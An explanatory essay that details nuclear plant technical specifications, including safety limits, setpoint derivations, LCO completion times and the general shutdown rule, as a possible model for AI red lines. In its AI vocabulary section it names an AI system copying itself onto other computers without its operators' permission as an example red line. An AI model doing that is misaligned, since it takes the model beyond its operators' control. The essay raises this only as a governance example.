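# Nuclear technical specifications and limiting conditions for operation as a model for AI red lines

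## What are nuclear technical specifications, and what is an AI red line?

Technical specifications are the part of a nuclear power plant's operating licence that sets limits on how the plant may run. They also specify what operators must do when the plant is outside a limit, and which tests they must carry out to check whether it is within its limits. In the United States, they form Appendix A of the licence (Lochbaum 2013, *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*), so an operator who ignores them violates the licence.

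An AI red line is a behaviour, use or level of risk that an AI developer or a government says must not occur. Red lines are newer and much looser than nuclear technical specifications, but both are meant to settle beforehand, in writing, the point at which a dangerous technology has to stop. Reactors have run under such limits since at least the 1960s, and the limits are hard to understand without some idea of what they protect.

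### Barriers, accidents and the safety analysis

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction. The fragments, called fission products, are intensely radioactive, and most of reactor safety consists of preventing their release. Three physical barriers hold them in. The innermost is the fuel cladding, the sealed metal tube around the fuel pellets. The second is the coolant system boundary, the vessel, pipes and pumps that hold the water carrying heat away from the core. The outermost is the containment, a strong, nearly leak-tight structure that encloses the other two. Fission products keep producing heat as they decay after the chain reaction stops, so a reactor that is shut down still needs cooling and safety rules.

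To get a licence to run a nuclear plant, a company must first file a safety analysis with the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The analysis is a set of calculations showing that the plant survives a defined list of accidents, called design basis accidents. The standard example is a large coolant pipe breaking, so that the core starts to lose its water.

The word "defined" matters because nobody analyses everything that could go wrong. The list of events to analyse has traditionally come from one chapter of the NRC's manual for reviewing applications, and the general definitions in the regulations have never included criteria for choosing them. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, would add a definition, with draft guidance that sorts events mainly by how often their trigger is likely to occur. The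 same document describes how, after operating experience, the NRC had to go beyond the original list and write separate rules for plants that lose all alternating-current power and for plants whose control rods fail to go in when they should. Even in a field this well studied, people chose which events to analyse partly by judgement.

### What the law puts in the licence

Section 182a of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 (now the *License applications* section of the U.S. Code) requires a license applicant to state technical specifications in enough detail for the regulator to find that the plant will adequately protect public health and safety. These specifications "shall be a part of any license issued."

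The detailed requirements for technical specifications are in 10 CFR 50.36, a regulation that the NRC's predecessor first issued in December 1968. Its current text, *Technical specifications* in the eCFR (the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations), requires that the specifications be "derived from the analyses and evaluation included in the safety analysis report". A plant's limits are therefore supposed to be the conditions under which its safety calculations hold, which is most of what makes them interesting as a model. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, explains that if the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, then 1,325 is the limit.

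The regulator may add specifications it finds appropriate to those derived from the safety analysis. The applicant must also submit a summary of the reasons for each specification, known as the bases, but these are not part of the specifications and are not binding in the same way. For old licences that never designated any technical specifications, the entire safety analysis report counts as the specifications under the regulation.

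This is the wording as of July 2026, and it may change. A May 2025 executive order required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and issue final rules within 18 months. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) summarises the 17 main provisions of the July proposal, and none of them is about 50.36 itself.

### The categories

The regulation sorts the contents of technical specifications into categories, beginning with safety limits and the settings of automatic protection, followed by limiting conditions for operation (LCOs). These are easy to confuse, but the differences between them are useful for thinking about AI red lines.

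- A **safety limit** bounds a process variable, such as coolant pressure, in order to protect a barrier, and if the plant exceeds it the operators must shut the reactor down and may not restart until the NRC authorises it.
- A **trip setpoint** is the value at which automatic protection acts, chosen so that it corrects the trouble before the variable gets as far as the safety limit, and if the operators find that this protection does not work they must take appropriate action, which may include a shutdown, and report it.
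- An **LCO** sets the lowest performance of equipment, or the range of a variable, that the licence requires for safe operation, and when the plant falls short the operators must shut down or follow whatever remedy the specifications permit until they have put it right.

A plant may well reach a setpoint during a routine problem, and the equipment responds before the barriers are at risk. Exceeding a safety limit means that the equipment has failed to stop something. An LCO usually applies earlier than either, when nothing has happened to the reactor but somebody finds, for example, a pump that would not start if it were needed.

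Each reactor has its own specifications, but most now follow a template for their make of reactor. In the 2021 revision of the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* for Westinghouse plants, the safety limits fit on a single page. One of them is a coolant pressure of 2,735 pounds per square inch, a figure in brackets because each plant supplies its own. About a hundred LCOs follow, though no one plant needs them all because some are alternatives for different containment designs. Many cover equipment that is idle on a normal day, such as emergency cooling, backup power and the valves that seal the containment.

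What earns an item an LCO? Since 1995 the regulation has had four criteria, and meeting any one is enough:

1. It is an installed instrument that detects, and shows in the control room, a significant abnormal degradation of the coolant system boundary.
2. It is a variable, design feature or operating restriction that the safety analysis takes as a starting condition for an accident that threatens or defeats a barrier.
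3. It is equipment on the main path by which the plant is supposed to bring such an accident under control.
4. Operating experience, or a probabilistic risk assessment (an estimate of how often different chains of failures would occur and what they would lead to), has shown it to be significant to public health and safety.

The second and third criteria tie LCOs directly to the safety analysis. If a calculation begins with the water at a certain temperature, the plant has to keep the water there, or the calculation no longer applies. The fourth criterion instead covers equipment that would never have been identified by analyzing the listed accidents. The training manual's example is the instrumentation that responds when the control rods fail to insert, which is one of the accidents the regulator had to add later.

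Surveillance requirements are tests, calibrations and inspections which show that the plant is meeting its LCOs. Lochbaum's example is the accumulators, tanks of borated water under gas pressure that empty into the reactor vessel if a pipe breaks. The template's LCO requires four of them, because the analysis assumes that the water from one will be lost through the break. A surveillance requirement has the operators confirm at least every 12 hours that each holds between 7,853 and 8,171 gallons. Design features are characteristics such as materials and geometry that would significantly affect safety if altered. Administrative controls cover how people run the plant, including staffing, procedures, record-keeping, audits and reports, so a plant can break its technical specifications by having too few people on shift.

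### "Operable" and the six modes

Two definitions are especially important here. The first is "operable". In the template, equipment is operable when it can perform its specified safety function and everything it needs for that function (instruments, controls, electrical power, cooling water, lubrication) can also do its part. A pump in perfect condition is inoperable if the cooling water it needs is missing. The definition covers whether the pump could do its job in an accident, not just whether it is running now or has a known fault.

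The other term is "mode". An LCO applies only in stated modes, because a reactor at full power and a reactor with its lid off can go wrong in different ways. The Westinghouse template has six modes. K-effective, the template's measure of the chain reaction, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous one. When it equals 1, the reaction just sustains itself.

| Mode | Name | k-effective | Power, % of rated | Average coolant temperature |
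|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power operation | 0.99 or more | above 5 | – |
| 2 | Startup | 0.99 or more | 5 or less | – |
| 3 | Hot standby | below 0.99 | – | 350°F or more |
| 4 | Hot shutdown | below 0.99 | – | between 200°F and 350°F |
| 5 | Cold shutdown | below 0.99 | – | 200°F or less |
| 6 | Refuelling | – | – | – |

Each plant again fills in its own temperatures. Mode 6 begins when workers loosen the first bolt holding down the reactor vessel head. Equipment requirements depend on the mode. For example, the plant needs all four accumulators in modes 1 and 2, and in mode 3 while the coolant pressure is above 1,000 pounds per square inch, but it needs none below that pressure.

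### The vocabulary of AI limits

AI governance has nothing as settled as nuclear technical specifications, but it does have a working vocabulary. Most of it concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which might be able to severely harm the public.

A red line is something that must not occur, such as an AI system copying itself onto other computers without its operators' permission. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer says that stronger safeguards are needed, such as the point at which a model could give someone with ordinary scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. A *risk threshold* is a level of risk, stated as likelihood and severity of harm, above which an activity is unacceptable. As a hypothetical example, a company might refuse to release any model that carried more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of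 an accident killing a thousand people. A *safeguard* is a measure that reduces the risk from a model, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, or security that stops thieves from copying the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior). A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on severe risks, thresholds and safeguards, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

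Crossing a capability threshold is closer to a nuclear plant's change of mode than to exceeding a safety limit. Different requirements then apply, but the crossing does not in itself mean that anything has gone wrong or that the model has to be switched off. A red line has the force of a safety limit, although a safety limit, unlike a red line, is a bound on something an instrument can measure.

### Which nuclear comparison

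People who write about AI often compare it to nuclear technology, though usually for a different purpose. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and sorted them into four groups. Three are mostly about nuclear weapons and the rivalry around them: how scientists and governments first tried to control atomic energy, how rival powers deter one another, and whether AI needs treaties or an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear materials. These arguments are about how states behave towards each other and have little bearing on how a regulator should decide whether a particular machine may run.

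The fourth group, which Hatz describes as relatively new and quite optimistic, looks at domestic safety regulation and uses nuclear power as one of its models, alongside aviation, medicines and finance. Some writers in this group want a single outside body with a clear mandate to audit developers. Ortega (2025) wants developers to decide in advance which events count as reportable incidents, and Trout (2024) draws on the special liability rules for nuclear operators. Hatz does not mention technical specifications when describing this work. The closest proposal is "affirmative safety" (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024), under which developers would have to show that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set in advance.

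Many critics reply that the two fields are too different for the comparison to help, because AI is software, it changes quickly, and experts disagree about what its risks are. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can teach us why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That seems right, and it is a good reason to look at the nuclear limits in some detail before deciding whether to borrow them.

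The problem with affirmative safety is that it assumes the developer can work out the risk. A reactor operator can do this, within limits, by using a hazard model, which describes, quantitatively where possible, how a measured state leads to harm. For example, high pressure strains steel, strained steel can crack, and a crack lets out water that the core needs. Engineers have tested these steps. Nobody has a validated model linking an AI system's score on a biology test to the number of people hurt. That harm would also depend on a person's intentions, a laboratory, luck, and what others do to prevent it. This leaves open the question of what AI limits can be based on.

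The answer may depend on what the limit applies to. It could apply to the hazard itself, meaning what a model can do or how much risk it carries, or to the state of the safeguards around the model, much as an LCO requires four full accumulators. Limits on safeguards look easier to use because anyone can check a tank without calculating an accident, although analysts had to study an accident to decide that four tanks were needed and how full they had to be.

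## How does a reactor's safety analysis become a limit with a number?

Two safety limits in the Westinghouse template show how engineers turn a safety analysis into a number. Both apply to pressurised water reactors, where high pressure keeps the coolant almost entirely liquid. The first is a coolant pressure of 2,735 pounds per square inch (psi), which engineers can calculate with some arithmetic from the load that an engineering code allows the steel to bear. The second is a ratio of 1.17, which concerns boiling on the surface of the fuel and is based on more than a thousand experiments.

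### From design pressure to safety limit

The coolant system of a Westinghouse reactor has a design pressure of 2,500 pounds per square inch absolute (psia), which is measured from a vacuum. Gauges in the plant measure from the pressure of the surrounding air, so they read about 14.7 psi less, and engineers write those readings as "psig".

During an upset the pressure may go somewhat above the design figure. Under the pressure vessel code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a reactor vessel may briefly reach 110% of its design pressure. A different code covers the pipes, valves and fittings, and allows 120%. The same water fills all of them, so the lower allowance decides the limit:

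2,500 × 1.10 = 2,750 psia

2,750 − 14.7 ≈ 2,735 psig

The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (2005), the volume of bases that accompanies the template, gives a derivation barely longer than this one. The 10% is a convention of the code and is not recalculated for each plant.

The steel has also withstood pressures above the safety limit. Before the plant first operates, with no fuel in the core, engineers fill the system with water and pressurize it to 125% of design pressure, or roughly 3,110 psig, which is about 375 psi above the limit.

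That test was on new steel, though, and a vessel's strength can change. Steel is less ductile when cold, so the NRC treats the same excess pressure as more serious when the reactor is shut down. Operators then have five minutes to bring the pressure back within the limit, compared with an hour when the reactor is at power. They do not have to cool the plant further, because cooling would add thermal stress to a vessel already under excess pressure.

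### The settings below the limit

The pressure should never reach 2,735 psig, and several safeguards act at lower pressures to prevent it. The valve, trip and operating pressures in this table are typical, but each plant has its own.

| Pressure, psig | What happens there |
|---|---|
| about 3,110 | Strength test before first operation |
| 2,735 | Safety limit |
| 2,485 | Safety valves open |
| 2,385 | Reactor trips on high pressure |
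| 2,235 | Normal operation |
| 1,850 | Emergency cooling starts on low pressure |

The safety valves sit on the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the whole system. To decide how large they must be, analysts calculate what happens if the turbine suddenly stops taking steam. Heat builds up in the reactor coolant, which expands and raises the pressure. The analysts make the case more severe by assuming that the loss of the turbine does not itself trigger a reactor shutdown. They also ignore six devices that would normally help, including the pressurizer's water spray, its power-operated relief valves and the system that dumps steam past the turbine. They do assume that the safety valves on the steam side open and that feedwater keeps flowing. Valves that hold the pressure to 110% of design in this calculation should hold it lower in a real event, when some of the ignored equipment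 would probably work.

The valves usually open within 1% of the design pressure, about 250 psi below the safety limit. That margin has to cover the possibility that a valve opens slightly late, the extra pressure it needs to open fully, and the coolant's continued expansion in the meantime. It also has to cover the difference between the pressure in the pressurizer and the higher pressure at the outlet of the coolant pumps.

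The high-pressure trip comes 100 psi earlier, so the reactor normally shuts down before the valves have to open. The main worry here is instrument error, because a sensor that reads low will trip the reactor late. Engineers therefore choose the pressure at which the safety analysis assumes the trip will come, then set the actual trip below it by as much as the instruments could be wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that the sensor may be off by 15 psi, that it may drift by 10 psi between calibrations, and that the electronics may add 6 psi of error. These errors total 31 psi, but independent errors seldom all go the wrong way together, so engineers usually take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 19 psi. Errors that always push in the same direction do not cancel like this, so engineers add them in full.

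A second number, the allowable value, is used to identify instruments that have drifted too far since their last test. For the low-pressure signal that starts emergency cooling, the NRC's template has a setpoint of 1,850 psig and an allowable value of 1,839 psig. The setpoint is the higher of the two because the danger here is low pressure. The gap between them varies by instrument. It is 40 psi for low steam line pressure and about a quarter of a psi for high containment pressure.

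An instrument can meet its allowable value and still be failing, so each channel also has an "as-found" tolerance. If technicians find the setpoint outside this tolerance, they must check that the channel is working properly before returning it to service. When they finish, they must leave the setpoint within an "as-left" tolerance of the intended setting or declare the channel inoperable.

### The boiling crisis

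The 1.17 limit protects the fuel cladding. In a hot part of the core, small bubbles form on the surface of a fuel rod, break away and carry heat with them. This process, called nucleate boiling, cools the rod very well. If the rod gives off too much heat, the bubbles merge into a film of steam. Steam carries heat away far less well than water, so the cladding temperature jumps. The hot zirconium in the cladding can then react with the water to form a weaker oxide, which may break and let fission products into the coolant.

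Engineers call the change to a steam film departure from nucleate boiling (DNB), or the boiling crisis. The heat flux, meaning the heat leaving each unit of the rod's surface, at which it happens is the critical heat flux. The safety limit applies to the departure from nucleate boiling ratio:

DNBR = predicted critical heat flux ÷ actual heat flux

At a DNBR of 2, the rod gives off half the heat predicted to cause the crisis. The predictions have errors, so the limit has to be higher than the 1 that would be enough if they were perfect. How much higher depends on how large those errors are.

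The NRC wants at least a 95% probability, at a 95% confidence level, that the hottest rod does not reach the crisis in normal operation or in the kinds of upset that a plant can expect. The requirement is a probability because rods in what look like the same conditions do not all reach the crisis at the same heat flux. Engineers can only estimate that scatter from the experiments done so far, and the confidence level allows for the possibility that those experiments showed less scatter than there really is.

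### How scatter becomes 1.17

*New Westinghouse Correlation WRB-1 for Predicting Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles* (Motley, Hill and colleagues, 1984) describes where the number came from. Over about six years, Westinghouse had bundles of 9 to 25 rods tested at Columbia University. The rods were 8 or 14 feet long and heated by electricity instead of uranium. The engineers had noticed that the critical heat flux falls in a nearly straight line as the share of steam in the water rises. They built a formula around that line and added terms for pressure, flow, rod length and the spacing of the grids that hold the rods apart, partly by what they call extensive trial and error.

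They then divided the measured critical heat flux by the predicted one for each of 1,147 runs. The average of this ratio, *m*, was 1.0043, so the formula was almost exactly right on average. The standard deviation, *s*, was 0.0873, so predictions for individual runs were typically off by 8 or 9%.

If *r* is this ratio, a rod's true critical heat flux is *r* times the prediction. The rod is safe as long as its actual heat flux is lower than that, so its DNBR must be greater than 1/*r*. A low *r* is dangerous because the rod can bear less heat flux than the formula predicts, so engineers need a value that *r* exceeds 95% of the time.

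If *r* follows a bell curve whose average and spread are known exactly, that value is *m* − 1.645*s*. With a finite number of experiments, they use a larger multiplier, the tolerance factor *k*, to get 95% confidence as well. Statisticians have tabulated it, and for 1,147 runs it is about 1.72. So

limit = 1 ÷ (*m* − *k*·*s*) = 1 ÷ (1.0043 − 1.72 × 0.0873) = 1 ÷ 0.854 ≈ 1.17

If the hottest rod in a core is at exactly 1.17, it has about a one in twenty chance of reaching the boiling crisis. The other rods have a lower chance, and the crisis does not always break the cladding.

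Westinghouse's earlier formula, W-3, needed a limit of about 1.3. With WRB-1, a rod could therefore run at about 85% of its predicted critical heat flux instead of about 77%. The margin shrank because Westinghouse could predict the fuel's behaviour more accurately, not because the fuel was tougher. Mitry, at Duke Power Company, fitted another formula for similar fuel to 1,004 measurements from 22 Westinghouse test sections. He got an average of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.0942, which by the same arithmetic would mean a limit of about 1.19, close to the limit for WRB-1.

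### What the regulator did with the data

The NRC reviewed the 1.17 limit in 1978, and Motley and colleagues reprint the review. The NRC staff ran about 300 calculations with their own computer code to check the water conditions that Westinghouse had calculated for its tests. The two codes generally agreed to within 2%. The staff traced one larger discrepancy to a power distribution that Westinghouse had not scaled properly, which made its results slightly too cautious.

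The staff's main objection was to the statistics. The 1,147 runs came from 24 series of tests, most with a different arrangement of rods and grids, and Westinghouse had pooled them as if they were one large experiment. Pooling is valid only if the series differ from each other by chance alone. The staff made 16 comparisons and found the expected amount of variation in three. In most of the others, the series differed far more than chance would explain. A few comparisons showed too little variation because Westinghouse had tuned the formula on those same series.

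In one series of 36 runs, six fell below the value of *r* that corresponds to 1.17, when fewer than two should have. None of the 36 reached the overall average. An engineer relying on the pooled figures would have been badly wrong about that arrangement.

So the staff separated the two spacer grid designs, R and L, and accounted for the variation between series as well as within them. The values of *k* below follow from their figures.

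| Data | Runs | Effective sample size | *m* | *s* | *k* | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, as Westinghouse proposed | 1,147 | 1,147 | 1.0043 | 0.0873 | 1.72 | 1.17 |
| R grid | 970 | about 634 | 1.0084 | 0.0871 | 1.75 | 1.17 |
| L grid | 177 | about 14 | 0.9818 | 0.0968 | 2.61 | 1.37 |

The limit for the R grid stayed at 1.17. The L grid had 177 runs, but they came from only five series, whose results differed so much that the runs were worth about 14 independent measurements. Most of the L grid's penalty came from this shortage of data. With the same average and scatter but unlimited data, its limit would be about 1.22 instead of 1.37. The staff told Westinghouse that more tests or a better formula could lower the limit.

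They also noticed that parts of the formula made little physical sense. For instance, it has a term for the heated length of the rod, which should be unnecessary in a formula that already uses the local conditions. They allowed this anyway, because the resulting errors were already included in the measured scatter. But they prohibited using the formula for rod sizes, spacings or water conditions outside the range of the tests. A limit can evidently rest on a pattern that nobody fully understands, provided that people have measured how reliable it is and use it only within the range they tested.

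An electric test rig might also behave differently from a reactor. Strong currents can bend the rods magnetically, so the test bundles had extra support grids that real fuel lacks. These grids might have stirred the water and improved the cooling. Other laboratories had found that such stirring dies out within 8 to 10 inches. In the tests closest to the real fuel, the extra grids were at least 10 inches from where the crisis usually began, and the staff asked for no correction.

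Westinghouse had to return to the NRC when it changed the fuel. By 1984 it wanted to keep the limit of 1.17 for two new designs with different grids. It ran new tests on one design, and those tests alone would have supported a limit of 1.122. It had not tested the other, but the NRC accepted that one because its dimensions lay within the tested range and the formula had worked for two similar designs.

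In addition to the 1.17 limit, the NRC's 1978 letter required allowances of 4% for errors in Westinghouse's core code and 1% for errors in calculating how upsets unfold, plus a penalty for fuel rods that bow. No instrument in the control room displays DNBR, so engineers work out which combinations of power, pressure and temperature keep it above the limit, and they set the automatic trips to act before the reactor leaves that region.

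### What the two numbers rest on

Each derivation starts from a quantity that instruments can measure directly, such as pressure, or that can be calculated from measurements, such as DNBR. Each limit protects a barrier whose breaking point people have tested, by pressurizing the vessel or by heating rods until they reached the boiling crisis. Each derivation ends with a written margin that a reviewer can dispute, as the NRC did over the L grid.

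Repeatability seems to be the hardest requirement to satisfy elsewhere. When Westinghouse repeated its boiling tests, the results had a standard deviation of about 4%. That accounts for only about a fifth of the variance around WRB-1, and the rest presumably comes from the formula. With an average of 1 and *k* at 1.72, a standard deviation of 0.3 would push the limit to about 2.1, and one of 0.5 would push it to about 7, so that a rod could run at only a seventh of its predicted critical heat flux. At around 0.58 the denominator reaches zero, and no value of DNBR would give the engineers the assurance they wanted. Too little data has the same effect. With only two runs, *k* is about 26, and even WRB-1's modest scatter would leave them with no usable limit.

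Neither derivation includes an estimate of how many people a broken barrier would hurt. The engineers only had to connect a reading to the state of a barrier, which takes far fewer steps than connecting an AI system's test score to a number of casualties.

### Which conditions earn an LCO

The second and third of the four criteria for an LCO apply directly to these two calculations. The boiling analysis starts with the coolant at a certain pressure, temperature and flow, so an LCO keeps all three within bounds. The pressure analysis depends on the safety valves opening, so they have an LCO too, as do the instruments that trip the reactor.

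Technical specifications had no such criteria for most of their history. The 1968 regulation did not settle which parts of a very long safety analysis needed a limit. From 1969 onwards, the specifications came to include nearly every NRC requirement for running a reactor (Federal Register, 1995). A plant needs the NRC's approval to change its specifications, so applications for licence amendments rose several-fold. The NRC judged that this had distracted its staff and the operators from the most important requirements, and that safety had suffered. When it proposed the criteria as a regulation, the NRC (1994) blamed an "overly-broad use of technical specifications".

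In 1979 an NRC appeal board, ruling on the Trojan plant in Oregon, had already interpreted the scope of technical specifications more narrowly, as conditions needed to prevent an immediate threat to the public. In 1982 the NRC proposed splitting the specifications into a binding tier and a supplementary tier that operators could mostly change on their own. It shelved the plan, partly because it could not work out how to decide which requirements belonged in each tier. Two studies in 1985, one by NRC staff and one by an industry group, suggested criteria, and the NRC published a version with three of them as an interim policy in 1987. It tested them on the existing templates and in 1988 sent the Westinghouse owners' group its conclusions on which requirements had to stay. New templates followed in 1992, a final policy statement with the fourth criterion in 1993, and the regulation in 1995.

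An operator could move requirements that met none of the criteria into other documents, such as the safety analysis report, where it could make many changes without asking the NRC first. Safety limits were exempt from this sorting because they protect the barriers so directly. The change was voluntary. According to the final policy statement, 25 of the 29 people who commented on the interim policy broadly supported it, and 23 of the 29 spoke for the industry. Grimes (1994), an NRC director, enclosed the statement with a letter to Marvin Lewis, a member of the public in Philadelphia. Lewis was worried that operators could now alter limits without a licence amendment, and so without giving outsiders a chance to intervene. Grimes replied that, under existing rules, the NRC would still have to approve some changes to the relocated requirements.

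The fourth criterion, based on operating experience and risk assessment, caused the most trouble. An industry commenter argued that it went beyond the adequate protection that the law requires. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety asked for more guidance on what "significant to public health and safety" meant. Another commenter wanted the reference to operating experience removed, arguing that it was subjective and that no equipment would qualify on that ground alone. The NRC kept the wording. It named four systems that qualified, including one that injects a neutron-absorbing liquid into a boiling water reactor, and said it would refine the phrase as it gained experience with risk assessment. The threshold for the fourth criterion is therefore left to judgement, whereas engineers can apply the other three by consulting the design or the accident analysis.

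The case for having criteria at all also rested on judgement. The NRC called the harm done by overgrown specifications "adverse but unquantifiable". One commenter found this odd from an agency that claims to quantify the risks of nuclear power, and wrote, "Perhaps if it is unquantifiable, the alleged adverse impact does not really exist." The NRC agreed in the Federal Register that there were limits to what it could quantify, but said they would not stop it from improving the rules. That was probably the right decision, although the commenter had a point, since the NRC had measured the growth of the paperwork but not its effect on safety.

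## What must operators do when a condition is not met, and how long do they have?

A plant that fails to meet an LCO rarely has to shut down straight away. The specifications list the ways it can fall short, called conditions, and give each a required action and a completion time. Under the rule for the electricity supply, for example, operators may have three days or no time at all, depending on what has broken.

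### The power supply

Even after a reactor shuts down, it needs electricity to run the pumps that carry decay heat away from the fuel. This power normally comes from the grid. If the grid fails, diesel generators on the site start automatically. LCO 3.8.1 in the NRC template for Westinghouse plants requires two separate circuits from the grid and two diesel generators in modes 1 to 4, which range from full power down to hot shutdown. Each diesel generator supplies one of two duplicate sets of safety equipment, called "trains", and either train can handle a design basis accident by itself. Some plants must also have working load sequencers, which connect the pumps to a diesel generator one after another to avoid overloading it.

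| Out of service | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| One grid circuit | 72 hours to restore it |
| One diesel | 72 hours to restore it |
| Two grid circuits | 24 hours to restore one |
| One grid circuit and one diesel | 12 hours to restore either |
| One load sequencer | 12 hours to restore it |
| Both diesels | 2 hours to restore one |
| Three or more of the four sources | None: begin the general shutdown rule at once |

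Operators get a day to deal with the loss of both grid circuits, but only two hours for the loss of both diesels. The NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a model text for approving changes to completion times, explains that several accident analyses assume the grid has already failed and so rely on the diesels. A plant with no grid circuits can therefore still do everything those analyses require, but a plant with no diesels can do it only while the grid keeps working.

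Operators have only 12 hours when one circuit and one diesel are out of service, even though two different kinds of source remain. This is probably because both remaining sources may feed the same switchboard, where a single fault could cut them off together.

All these times limit how long a plant may run without its usual backup equipment. The safety analysis assumes that something else fails during an accident, such as a diesel generator that doesn't start. If a diesel is already out of service, the plant can still handle an accident, but only if nothing else fails. The NRC typically suspends the requirement to withstand that extra failure while operators are within a completion time.

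### One failed diesel, hour by hour

Suppose a plant is at full power when one of its diesel generators, A, fails to start in a test at 8 a.m. on Monday. The operators declare it inoperable, and several time limits start at once.

By 9 a.m. the operators must check that both grid circuits have power and that the breakers are in the right positions. They must repeat the check at least every eight hours, because train A now has no other power source.

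The next deadline concerns pairs of equipment. A pump counts as operable if it has either normal or emergency power, so the pumps on train A remain operable even though their diesel generator has failed. But suppose mechanics have already taken apart the matching pump on train B. If the grid failed, neither pump would work. The operators have until noon, four hours after finding this combination, to fix the problem or declare the train A pump inoperable too. If they declare it inoperable, they must follow the rules for losing both pumps, which are usually much stricter.

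By 8 a.m. on Tuesday they must establish that diesel B does not have the same fault. (The 24-hour limit may differ from plant to plant.) Two engines of the same make, with the same mechanics and fuel supplier, can easily fail for the same reason, such as contaminated fuel that might have gone into both tanks. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and it matters because the case for two diesels depends on them not failing together. The operators may either work out what went wrong with A and show that B is unaffected, or simply start B. Starting B is quicker, but it proves only that B starts today and would not reveal a hose that is slowly wearing through.

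If diesel B also turns out to be inoperable, the operators have two hours to restore one of the diesels. If B is operable but a grid circuit fails, they have 12 hours to restore either the circuit or diesel A.

Diesel A must be operable again by 8 a.m. on Thursday, unless the NRC agrees to waive the deadline. Otherwise the operators have until 2 p.m. to reach mode 3, hot standby, and until 8 p.m. to reach mode 4, hot shutdown. The plant can therefore take up to 84 hours from the failed test to reach hot shutdown. If the mechanics finish the repair during the shutdown, the operators may stop and return to power.

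Operators do not have to continue to cold shutdown, even though the LCO applies in mode 4 and a diesel generator is still out of service. This makes some sense for an electrical fault, because a hot plant can use its own steam to drive a pump that feeds water to the steam generators, whereas a cold one depends on electric pumps.

### The general shutdown rule

No set of specifications can list every combination of failures, so LCO 3.0.3 provides a default shutdown requirement. It applies when operators have missed a required action and the specifications give no next step, when the specifications have no action for the situation, or when an action directs operators to LCO 3.0.3. Operators must start shutting down the plant within an hour. They must reach mode 3 within 7 hours, mode 4 within 13 and mode 5, cold shutdown, within 37, all counted from when LCO 3.0.3 begins to apply. They can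 stop the shutdown if they correct the problem.

This rule applies immediately when a plant loses three of the four power sources, both trains of the spray that cools the containment, every required leak detector, or two of the four accumulators that would flood the core after a pipe break. As Lochbaum explains, operators have 72 hours to correct the boron concentration in a single accumulator, or 24 hours to fix any other fault in it, before a six-hour deadline for shutting down begins. With two accumulators out, they have seven hours in total, starting when they discover the second fault.

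The rule originally gave plants like these one hour to reach hot standby, according to *Draft Traveler for NRC Feedback* (Mann, 2021), an industry proposal to revise it. An NRC letter in 1980 changed this to one hour to prepare and six hours to get there. In the first hour, operators can stop any maintenance and testing under way, plan the shutdown and warn the grid's dispatcher that the grid will soon lose a large power station.

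The later stages are slower because modes 4 and 5 each require cooler water than the mode before. Cooling thick steel too quickly stresses it, and the plant has to cool down with whatever equipment still works.

Mann argues that even this timetable is often too quick. Most of the equipment that triggers the rule is on standby, so its failure does not disturb a plant running steadily. But going from full power to cold shutdown uses many systems and procedures, and operators seldom do it at short notice. A review of reports from 2010 to 2020 found 52 immediate shutdowns required by the specifications in about 1,000 reactor-years. Operators completed only about half of the shutdowns they began under LCO 3.0.3, because they often solved the problem first. The draft would give them 24 hours instead of one before they had to start shutting down, if they had not entered the rule deliberately and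 they assessed and managed the risk.

The NRC accepts part of this argument. Its enforcement guidance, which Mann quotes, describes full power and cold shutdown as the two safest states for a plant and warns that moving between them may increase risk. LCO 3.0.3 also gives operators the same hour however serious the problem is, whether they have lost the control room's air conditioning or three power sources. But the extra time in the draft could also apply to the lost power sources, where the case for waiting a day looks much weaker. The review shows that more time would avoid some shutdowns, but it does not measure whether the plants would be safer.

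### How a test becomes a deadline

A standby diesel generator can be broken for weeks without anybody noticing, so operators have to test it. The NRC template has more than a dozen surveillance requirements for the power supply. These are some of them, with the usual figures.

| Test | Interval |
|---|---|
| Start the diesel and reach a steady voltage and frequency | 31 days |
| Run it for at least an hour at 4,500 to 5,000 kilowatts | 31 days |
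| Check that its day tank holds at least 220 gallons of fuel | 31 days |
| Transfer fuel from the storage tank to the day tank | 92 days |
| Start it and reach the minimum voltage and frequency within 10 seconds | 184 days |
| Run it for 24 hours, at least two of them above 5,000 kilowatts | 18 months |
| Restart it, still hot, within 5 minutes of a long run | 18 months |
| Simulate a grid failure and check that the diesel starts and powers the safety equipment | 18 months |

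For the monthly start, operators may oil the diesel engine first, let it idle and bring it up to speed gradually, if the manufacturer recommends it. The ten-second start is closer to what the diesel would have to do in an accident. The analysis of a large pipe break includes the delay before the emergency pumps get power, so a diesel that took a minute to start would not satisfy it, even if it then ran perfectly.

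Operators don't do the fast start every month because tests do harm as well as good. The NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011), a guide to changing completion times and test intervals, makes this point. Tests wear out equipment and may take it out of service, and a technician may leave a valve or switch in the wrong position afterwards. Some tests can also upset the running plant, so operators normally do many of the 18-month tests with the reactor shut down.

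The template treats a failed test as a failure to meet the LCO, so the completion time begins as soon as the diesel fails to start. Missing a test can have the same result, even if nobody has found anything wrong. Otherwise, a company could avoid discovering failures by not testing. Most late tests would presumably pass, though, and a scheduling mistake is a poor reason to shut down a healthy plant. Operators who discover a missed test may therefore delay declaring the LCO unmet for up to 24 hours or one full test interval, whichever is longer, while they carry out the test. If they delay for more than 24 hours, they must evaluate the risk.

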